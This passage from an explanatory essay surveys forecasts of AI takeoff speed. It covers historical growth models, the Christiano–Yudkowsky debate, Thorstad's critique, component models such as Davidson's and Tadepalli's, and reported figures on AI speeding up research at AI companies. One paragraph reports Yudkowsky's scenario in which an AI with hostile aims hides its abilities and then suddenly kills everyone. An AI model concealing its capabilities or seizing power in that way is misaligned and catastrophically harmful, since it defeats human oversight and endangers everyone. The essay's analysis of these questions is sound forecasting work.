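Here y is world output, s is a constant, δ is a steady drift that usually represents decay, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. Without the drift and the shocks, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. Kremer's estimates of B for population were a little above 1. Roodman's preferred estimate for output since 10,000 BC is 0.55, which means each doubling takes about a third less time than the last.

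The shocks matter because their effects accumulate. An epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years also delays everything that depends on it. In Roodman's model, an explosion is still almost certain, and the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could grow enormously or collapse. In one of his simulations, growth used up natural resources and output crashed instead of exploding.

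The two approaches are similar over very long periods. If ever-faster modes kept replacing one another, each after a similar number of doublings, their lengths would add up to a finite time. Roodman therefore counts Hanson's scheme as accelerating growth built out of exponentials. The approaches differ greatly for a forecast of AI takeoff, which might involve only one switch. Hanson's next mode would have a steady doubling time once it took over, while the doubling time would keep changing under Roodman's law.

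Hanson's growth modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola. That comparison favours the modes less than it seems to, because they have many more adjustable parameters. Roodman's law has only four, and most of the actual figures since 10,000 BC fall near the middle of the range it predicts for them. It does badly for the Industrial Revolution, when growth was faster than it predicts, and for the period since 1960, when growth has been slower.

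### How good are the data?

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so for most of the record the output figures are little more than population estimates. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person per year for 10,000 BC and earlier. Between the few later dates with income estimates, he assumes income rose and fell with population. This makes average income drop slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

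The population estimates are weak too. One set of uncertainty ranges that Roodman uses is ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. For the hunting era, Hanson used a published estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman found that the density and land area used for that estimate give 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BC, so the corrected number would leave no steady growth to fit.

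Even if the estimates are right, they do not rise smoothly. In Kremer's figures, which Jones (1999) lists in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, population doubled from 50 to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BC. Under Kremer's law the next doubling should have taken 250 years, but it took about 1,100, ending around AD 600. A forecaster in AD 600 would have had good reason to think that growth was slowing permanently.

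Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect Roodman's forecast. Raising or lowering them in line with their uncertainty moves the median forecast year of the explosion only to 2043 or 2050. Recent data, which are far more accurate, have a much larger effect.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

World output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% a year in the 2010s, so its doubling time rose from about 14 years to 23. When Roodman fitted the model to data ending in 2000, the median forecast date for the explosion was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 delayed that date by 16 years, to 2047.

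The later forecast already looks unlikely to come true. For output to become infinite in 2047, with each doubling taking a third less time than the last, the first doubling after 2019 has to finish by about 2028. At 3% annual growth, it would finish in the early 2040s.

Hanson's preferred fit also overpredicts recent growth. It implies that output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series it doubled. Part of the gap arises because Hanson's data include a generous allowance for the growing quality and variety of goods. Without that allowance, the preferred fit still predicts about 2.4-fold growth, while the plain sum of exponentials comes close to the actual figure.

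The most likely cause of the slowdown is that people stopped having more children as output rose. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Kremer's law depends on a loop in which new ideas lead to more people, who then produce more ideas, and this change broke the loop. Output per person kept growing, at a very steady rate in the leading economies. In the United States, that growth has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820.

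Steady growth is hard to explain, however. Standard growth models produce it only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman let every input depend on output, growth almost always sped up or died away.

Some economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If it starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year, its first doubling takes 50 years and its second takes 100. The yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so a long-run graph of productivity looks like a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, add that professional forecasts also fit constant gains better than constant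 percentages.

Output can still grow by a steady percentage in such a world, since it also depends on the number of workers and machines. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) proposes how measured output could grow steadily even if the number of new goods per year stayed constant. So a constant doubling time for output doesn't imply that knowledge or technology has one.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on faster minds

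In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far this history applies to AI. Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gears led to steam engines, steam engines led to railways, and each tool made others cheaper or better. He argued that improvement is spread across the whole economy, and that no single machine can improve far beyond the tools it depends on. AI could still start a new growth mode with a much shorter doubling time for the whole economy.

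Yudkowsky replied that people with nearly the same brains produced all of these growth rates. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his example of researchers who think a million times as fast as people. He asks whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. If thinking were the only input, they would need 47 seconds. In practice they would have to wait for factories and experiments, but there is no reason why the wait should come to exactly a year and a half.

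Yudkowsky connects this with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument in the 1970s that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. For example, if unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high, a government may try to create jobs by raising inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they change their behaviour and the pattern disappears. Similarly, a doubling time measured while human brains stayed the same may not hold once the researchers themselves improve.

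The critique is sound, but it only gives a reason to reject a forecast, without supplying a new doubling time. It is also weaker against Hanson than against someone who extends the current rate, because Hanson expects the rate to change. In his preferred fit, the doubling time fell from 909 years to 6.3 years with almost no change in brains, so brains were never the only thing that determined the growth rate.

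Kremer's law narrows the disagreement further because it already includes one way for growth to increase research, by producing more researchers. AI systems that do research would restore that feedback loop, since a company can use its profits to run more of them. History therefore offers some guidance on what happens when the number of minds grows with output, but almost none on what happens when minds become faster or more capable, which is the case Yudkowsky cares about most.

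### Harder ideas and more researchers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad draws a different lesson from the economic record. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. His main evidence is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured research productivity as progress per unit of research effort.

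Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace held steady between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed eighteen times as much research effort by the end to keep up. By 2014, a research force of the 1971 size would have needed about 36 years for each doubling.

Thorstad cites similar declines in other fields. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

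A steady doubling time can thus hide a large change in the research effort behind it. Transistor counts doubled at a steady rate for four decades, but if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, they would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of 21, and each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the last.

Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also become less productive over time, because ideas get harder to find no matter who looks for them. Even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. He therefore thinks that predicting a long period of accelerating growth requires much stronger evidence than defenders of this prediction have offered.

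The usual reply to Thorstad is that ideas do get harder to find, but AI researchers can multiply. Bloom and colleagues' chip figures support this reply more than they support Thorstad. Over about 21 doublings of chip performance, each doubling took only 14% more research effort than the one before. If AI did the research and every doubling of chip performance also doubled the number of AI researchers, research effort would rise by 100% each time. Successive doublings would then take about 2, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 years. This corresponds to returns to research, r, of about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

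That calculation wrongly assumes that researchers never get in each other's way and that new chips replace old ones at once. A new design also needs a factory, which costs billions of dollars, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Those limits could stop an explosion in hardware, but they are separate from the claim that ideas get harder to find. If that were the only obstacle, the chip data would be easily consistent with an explosion.

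Data for the whole economy are less favourable. Roodman reports that Bloom and colleagues estimate the difficulty exponent β at 3.1 for the United States, so each doubling of productivity makes the next one about 8.6 times as hard. Doubling the number of researchers would fall far short of offsetting that increase.

But a growing economy can reinvest in more than research. Roodman's illustrative model lets people reinvest output in technology, machines, population and skills. If technology doubles, output at first doubles. The extra output pays for more machines, people and skills, which raise output again, and output eventually grows about a thousandfold in total. Growth can therefore accelerate as long as each doubling of technology makes the next one less than a thousand times as expensive. Roodman reworked Bloom and colleagues' figures to measure research by its cost, and found that each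 doubling makes the next one about 16 times as expensive.

This result depends heavily on population. If the number of workers does not rise with output, as it has not for decades, the eventual gain in the same model shrinks from a thousandfold to about sixfold. Sixteen is then too much, and growth slows. AI that could do most human work would restore the link, because output could again buy more workers. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, but whether it does depends on whether the workforce can grow along with the economy.

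### Will takeoff show up in world output?

Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any growing economy that doubled in one year would meet this condition, because it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone can build a very useful machine, someone can usually build a slightly less useful one, and people will pay for that too. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that the four-year doubling would come first at 69%, about four points lower than before Christiano's debate with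 Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky thinks economic output is the wrong measure of takeoff. Regulators can keep useful AI off the roads and out of hospitals for years, but they can't delay a catastrophe in the same way. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it could act on them. And some inventions, like the atomic bomb, have no weaker version a few years earlier that does part of the job. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, world output keeps growing at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. The four-year doubling never happens, and any one-year doubling would come too late for people to measure.

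The two forecasts can differ even if progress is smooth. Suppose AI adds a new part to the economy and the rest keeps growing 3% a year. If the AI part doubles every nine months, the four-year doubling finishes about eleven months before the one-year doubling starts, and Christiano is right. If it doubles every six months, the four-year doubling finishes about four months after the one-year doubling starts, which is too late for his forecast. The AI part's initial size makes no difference. In a 2021 written exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that AI would take about a year to double its impact around the time it matched human output. At that rate, the four-year doubling would finish well before the one-year doubling starts.

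AI progress in 2025 and 2026 fits Christiano's picture fairly well. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic suggests that AI already gives real but limited help with AI research. Yudkowsky had suggested that such mediocre systems might come only a month, or even an hour, before great ones, but they have already lasted much longer. Christiano also predicted that investment in AI would rise towards trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky thought his own view largely ruled out. By 2025 the biggest American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment.

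World output, on the other hand, has behaved as Yudkowsky expected so far. AI time horizons were doubling every few months by late 2026, but world output was still growing at about 3% a year. A long delay between capability and output is also compatible with Christiano's forecast, provided AI's growth stays gradual enough for output to catch up. Yudkowsky did slightly better on the one bet they agreed on, about how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave an early win higher odds than Christiano, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

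The two men also discussed a milestone that would come well before a four-year doubling. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. That would be more than triple the present growth rate. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like Christiano's forecast coming true.

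## What do models built from separate parts predict?

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman looked for curves that fit the whole economy. Forecasters of AI progress can instead give each input its own growth rate and write equations for how the inputs affect one another. These together determine the overall doubling time, which can change from year to year.

### Software, hardware and spending

An early example is the model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023. It splits the effective compute used in the largest training run into three factors:

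effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. That is a little over 13 doublings, though he considered anything from three to 27 plausible.

Davidson first worked out how long this would take if AI did none of the research. Effective compute would at first grow fivefold a year, doubling every five months. Growth would later slow to 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months, because one of the three factors, a company's share of the world's AI chips, can't keep rising forever. The 13 doublings would take about eight years. So the doubling time changes even without any feedback from AI.

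The full model treats human investment in more detail, which lengthens takeoff from eight years to twelve. When AI also takes over part of the research on software and hardware, and the resulting economic growth pays for larger training runs, takeoff shortens to five years and the average doubling time falls from about eleven months to four and a half.

Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The median takeoff was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 10 months and a tenth over 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, from about four months to 20 years, because the model leaves out sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and deploying new systems.

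### Three loops at different speeds

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better software, design better chips or, with the help of robots, build more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | 40 doublings |
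| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making the new chips: many months | 65% | 20 doublings |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 17 doublings, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought stresses that these numbers are very rough, and the percentages ignore human obstacles such as regulation.

The software loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything that goes into making robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns above 1. Returns in software are not guaranteed to exceed 1. Forethought still expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect the training data from their own staff.

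One of Forethought's scenarios begins with a burst of software progress that slows down after a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. The chip loops then drive progress, slowly at first. The doubling time of effective compute therefore falls, rises and falls again, and a forecaster who measured it during the software burst would badly overestimate progress over the next few years. In another scenario, without a software burst, progress continues at roughly its 2020–2024 pace after AI takes over the work, and becomes extremely fast only once the chip loops have had time to build up.

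### When fields help one another

Two feedback loops can together accelerate growth even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Both figures are below 1, so either loop would slow down by itself. But AI research labour is the product of software efficiency and compute, so the two gains add up to 1.2 doublings of labour. This is above 1, so growth accelerates.

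*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of sectors. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation matched to recent AI trends, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the equations still reach a singularity within six years.

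This makes an acceleration more likely than it seems from software data alone, but slower to arrive, since money and chips have to move through the economy. Davidson and colleagues also find that the explosion can happen even while there are tasks AI cannot yet do, provided AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli works out how fast is fast enough for AI research when compute and the number of human researchers are held fixed. In this model, research consists of many tasks that can only partly substitute for one another. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

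Each of the two sets a limit on research output:

output ≤ L + X and output ≤ L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is human labour, X is AI labour measured in equivalent researchers, a is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Greater efficiency raises X, and greater capability raises a. The table shows research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone, calculated from Tadepalli's equations with the paper's value of 0.61 for σ.

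| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 times | 5.4 | 64 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 | about 130,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by less than a third, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays at nine times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing to output, because the same labour is spread over more tasks. Lasting acceleration therefore requires both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do to increase quickly, and the slower of the two limits the acceleration.

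Tadepalli expresses each as a return to research, like r. Efficiency has been doubling about every 9 months, and research labour at leading companies about every 9.7 months. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labour gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. Given how METR's tasks are spread across lengths, each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the central figure to about 4.1, but that would change little because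 efficiency is the tighter limit.

The capability figure is probably too favourable, because some research tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than length. An experienced researcher may need only an hour to choose between two research directions, but a model with a two-hour horizon may still choose badly.

In 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, both returns were above 1, so a software intelligence explosion occurred. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress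 and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

A single doubling time fits the central estimate fairly well. With efficiency returns of 1.07 and a parallel exponent λ of 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would eventually take about 3% less time than the last. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the doubling time would have fallen by only a quarter. But at the top of the interval each doubling takes 22% less time than the last, and at the bottom each takes 66% longer.

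The model's largest omission is computing power for experiments. Compute in the model only runs AI researchers, so they never have to wait for a test to finish. If experiments are as hard to replace as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, many of the explosions in Tadepalli's simulations would not happen. Another omission may make explosions look less likely than they are. An AI with much better research judgement than any human counts only as a more efficient one, which may undervalue it. The growth rates also come from different periods. Finally, the model always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe fully automated research.

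### After full automation

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 forecast for Forethought starts from AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company, a case Tadepalli's model cannot cover. It combines estimates of the initial speed-up from full automation, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. It gives a 60% chance that software progress alone produces more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it produces more than ten years' worth in the same time.

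A "year of progress" here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly what companies had recently been achieving each year through software and hardware together. At that pace, a doubling takes 3.6 months. Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, so if it happened in one year, each doubling would take about five weeks on average. Ten years of progress in one year would be about 33 doublings, averaging eleven days each.

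Davidson and Houlden include experiments, unlike Tadepalli, but they set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1. With that value, adding AI researchers always speeds up progress somewhat, even if the hardware for experiments never grows. At an elasticity well below 1, the initial speed-up would be much smaller. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. On the other hand, their simulations hold compute constant, and growth in compute would speed up progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

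Davidson and Houlden's forecast is slower than that of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario's median forecast was eight months from an AI that codes better than any human to one that far exceeds the best human AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this gap represents about six years of progress, so crossing it in eight months would mean a doubling every twelve days. They put the chance of an explosion faster than that at very roughly 20%.

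### How much faster is research already?

These models need a figure for how much AI speeds up research today, and AI companies have started to publish such figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the staff's. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, the company's research labour would have quadrupled.

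It is clearly worth less, because over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had much more computing power as well. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

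Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet develop its own successor. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version and calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

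METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier pace, counting progress from every cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the comparison includes other companies' models. Both estimates are for well-defined tasks.

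Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much AI must speed up individual work to double the overall pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic employees' survey answers suggested that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making all research labour five times as fast would be enough. Its reading of the AI Futures Project's model puts the figure at about eight times.

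If overall progress rises as a power of the labour speed-up, a fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.8 times as fast using Redwood's guess, 1.6 times using the AI Futures figure and 1.3 times using Anthropic's. So people who agree on how much faster researchers work can still differ substantially on how much faster progress becomes. The survey answers may also be too high, since people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

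Part of the gap is arithmetic. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and growing compute each contribute half of AI progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. The rest of the gap depends on how research is organised. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research with three quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Companies have published far more about the first two than about the third.

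### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the automation of AI research and the takeoff that follows. Its first major milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The group originally estimated the date of this milestone from METR's time horizons. That required guessing how long a horizon would be enough, and it wasn't clear that any finite horizon would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

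The group's favourite simple method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially with a single doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The answer depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. The same method gives 13 months if uplift is 4, as Anthropic's employees estimated, and 44 months if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

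In the full model, the doubling time stays almost constant while AI is far from the milestone, then shrinks as the last coding tasks become automated and AI research speeds up. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which he took as a reason for more confidence. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that wanting to confirm its existing views may have influenced its choices, although it tried to make them before looking at the results.

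The August 2026 version also simulates the time needed to train new models, which earlier versions ignored. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out the automation of chip research and production, so the forecasters correct for it by hand. Eli Lifland shortens the model's takeoff, and another forecaster in the group caps its length in many of the simulations. The second forecaster also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case real research has slow steps that the equations omit. This forecaster also lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, judging the original figure too confident.

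### Do simple trends forecast better?

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight adjustable parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It extends current growth in compute and algorithms, assumes AI gradually takes over research, and predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's level. It reaches these figures without assuming complete automation of coding or superhuman research judgement, both of which drive the faster forecasts of the AI Futures Model.

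The case for fewer parameters is that errors accumulate. If a forecast is the product of eight independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3, and with 33 such inputs the factor is about 10. Real models aren't simple products, and a model with few parameters can seem precise only because it ignores things that matter. Still, a reader can check eight assumptions much more easily than 33.

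An even simpler method is to extend one trend, and we can test it on METR's time horizons. In early 2025 the leading horizon was one hour, and METR's main estimate of the doubling time was seven months. Extending that trend for 21 months gives eight hours in November 2026. The actual horizon was up to 27 hours, although on a newer set of tasks. So the horizon doubled almost five times instead of three, about 1.6 times as fast as forecast.

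According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. That range implies a horizon between 18 and 128 hours by November 2026, which includes the actual result but is too wide to be of much use. A forecaster in early 2025 had to choose between this poorly supported recent trend and a longer one that was about to fail.

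The trend did better in 2026. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to shift spending towards reinforcement learning. METR's estimate in November was still tenfold a year. The trend therefore held for most of the year despite a reasonable argument, based on its causes, that it would slow, and it may still do so.

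Component models have a shorter and more mixed record. The model behind *AI 2027* predicted an AI that codes better than any human in December 2028, while Lifland's median was 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Lifland now finds the later date more plausible. The AI Futures Project replaced that model in December 2025, and the new one forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then. The size of this change shows that the forecast depends heavily on the equations the group chooses.

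*AI 2027* itself has done better. The group calculates that real progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it includes. So the scenario was somewhat too fast, while METR's seven-month trend was much too slow. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts cover different quantities, the group graded its own predictions, and the scenario relied on its writers' judgement as well as on models. Neither forecast has been tested over a period in which AI did most of the research, which is when the two approaches should differ most.

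Simple trends are least reliable when growth changes speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the later gains. A component model would have helped only if its builders had included the new training method in advance.

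Modelling the parts separately is most useful when their growth rates can already be measured. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, so its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it was rising. Anyone who tracked the two companies separately could have predicted this acceleration. They could not have told from the data whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it earned most of the revenue, and Kokotajlo's group already assumes that its growth will slow to five- to sevenfold a year.
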